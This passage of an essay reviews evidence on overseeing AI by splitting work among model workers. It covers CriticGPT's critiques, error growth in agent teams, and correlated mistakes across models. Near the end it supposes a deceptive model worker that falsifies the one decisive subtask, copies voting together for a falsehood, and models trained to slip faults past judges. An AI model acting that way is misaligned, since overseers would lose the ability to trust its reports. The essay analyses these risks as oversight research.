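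CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported far more nonexistent bugs and more nitpicks. A critic can miss real faults or report false ones, much as a worker can under-edit or over-edit.

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers built a setting that rewarded longer or shorter lists of claims, so they could trade missed bugs against invented ones. They did not know which balance would be best for training.

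When contractors started from CriticGPT's list, they often deleted comments, and the edited critiques had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than the model's own while catching about as many real bugs. The contractors worked much like Verify voters in Soylent. In principle, invented bugs could also mislead reviewers into mistakes they would not otherwise have made.

CriticGPT also examined answers that one human rater had called "flawless", covering all kinds of requests. When it reported a problem, reviewers who saw its critique substantially lowered the answer's rating 24% of the time. A second rater without a critique did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Still, many people evidently approve faulty work when they judge alone.

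The programs were short, and the researchers did not study bugs spread across many lines. Those are the bugs that a subtask worker who sees only one part would be most likely to miss.

### Teams of language models

Developers now routinely divide work among several model-based agents, so there is recent evidence on whether errors pass from one agent to the next. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web research, software repair and financial analysis. It tested 260 combinations of task, model and team, each with the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

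Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in teams whose members worked separately and had their results merged at the end, and by a factor of 4.4 in teams with a coordinator who checked the results first. If errors were rare and independent, a checker would have to catch about three quarters of them to make that much difference. These factors are based on errors in the record of the agents' work, so a factor of 17 doesn't mean that a team failed 17 times as often.

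Dividing the work helped only on some tasks. On financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions, a team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each move limited the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent, partly because agents spent much of their fixed budget on messages to one another. Teams also tended to lose their advantage where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

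The researchers' statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so these patterns are not dependable forecasts. The planning result is more worrying for oversight, because checking a long argument may be more like planning than like financial analysis. Each step's meaning depends on the steps before it.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that MAST, a taxonomy of how teams of agents fail, sorts 1,642 records of agents' work from seven systems into 14 kinds of failure, in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross-purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. The paper also argues that checking each part can't replace checking the whole, because parts that each work as designed can still fail in combination. Soylent's mismatched cuts are a small example, since each worker's edit was reasonable.

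*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matches its case studies to MAST. In one, agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another, agents criticized one another's estimates until a correct minority gave way. The first case fits the premise that unchecked results pass upward, while the second suggests that adding critics can remove correct work.

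None of this gives a general failure rate for subtask workers. For instance, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) deliberately examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, which is useful for learning how mistakes spread or get corrected, but not how often they occur.

The risk of false agreement also affects debate, an oversight proposal in which models argue against each other before a judge. Debate judges usually read the whole debate, so they are less likely than Ought's judges to miss context. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which debate did not reliably beat simpler methods, such as asking one model several times and taking its most common answer. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) explains mathematically how splitting a task and cross-checking the parts can bring errors close to zero. It excludes debate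 because the theory requires sound checks, and a debater's message can be persuasive, confident and wrong.

### When workers make the same mistake

Voting and checking both work best when workers err independently. Mechanical Turk workers had different knowledge and habits, although they may have shared some gaps, such as not knowing what a GUI was. Models have more in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

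Using workers from several companies may reduce shared mistakes, since models from the same company made more similar mistakes. The benefit is limited because more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across companies, which makes the best available workers poor checks on one another.

The researchers also had some models grade others. The graders overrated weaker models because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it themselves. In decomposed oversight, such a checker would approve missing or altered evidence for the same reason the first worker let it through.

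*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested the effect on voting by putting multiple-choice legal questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If 15 voters were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right on 99.6% of questions.

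The effect on the ten-step example depends on where the errors coincide. If errors cluster in the same few reports, more reports have no errors, and the chance of a perfect result rises above 3%. If every worker fails on the same steps, voting can't correct those errors. In the extreme case, where each step has a 30% chance of being one that all workers get wrong, the chance of a perfect result stays at 3% however many votes the overseer collects.

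### Where the analogy breaks down

Oversight looks easier with subtask workers than with crowd workers, partly because repetition costs much less with models. Getting a lead of five votes on each of ten steps takes about 121 answers. At Soylent's top rate of eight cents a task, these would have cost $9.70, and each round would have required waiting for workers. An overseer can run a model that many times without recruiting anybody.

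Developers can also use training, rather than pay, to make a model more careful. Wu and colleagues generally found that further training on the lowest-level summaries improved ratings one level up. Fixing a fault in a model fixes it in every copy, whereas a requester has to instruct each new Turker from the beginning.

Oversight subtasks can also be narrower than edits. A worker who only judges whether a quote supports a claim cannot add unnecessary text, and the overseer can count the answers. The Soylent figures for bad rewrites are a poor guide to such tasks. They are more relevant to workers who write summaries, list the claims to check or explain faults, because those workers can still omit or add material.

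Other differences make the overseer's job harder. Soylent's Fix workers saw the whole paragraph, but a subtask worker in factored cognition may see much less, and in Ought's strictest formulation need not know what the overall question is about. Copies of one model also share more blind spots than different models do, so asking the same model again adds little new judgment.

Training can also make faults harder to find. A Turker who wants to get away with poor work can only guess what the requester will notice. A model gets feedback on a great many answers during training, so if the judges consistently miss certain faults, it can learn to produce faulty work that they accept. McAleese and colleagues warn that strong training on systematically flawed human judgments could be dangerous. Wu and colleagues' labelers rated each summary against its immediate input, so that process would not have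 taught the model to stop describing dances as marriages.

Lazy Turkers and Eager Beavers don't care which conclusion the requester reaches, so neither type covers deliberate deception. A deceptive worker might do nine subtasks perfectly and falsify the one that decides the outcome, and copies of the same model might all vote for the falsehood. Average error rates would then be a poor measure of the danger, because the errors would no longer be random.

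Two of the experiments included people who tried to mislead. Ought's experts chose quotes to support claims they knew to be false, and the contractors who tested CriticGPT tried to insert bugs that an earlier critic would miss. In both experiments, the workers who checked this material were honest.
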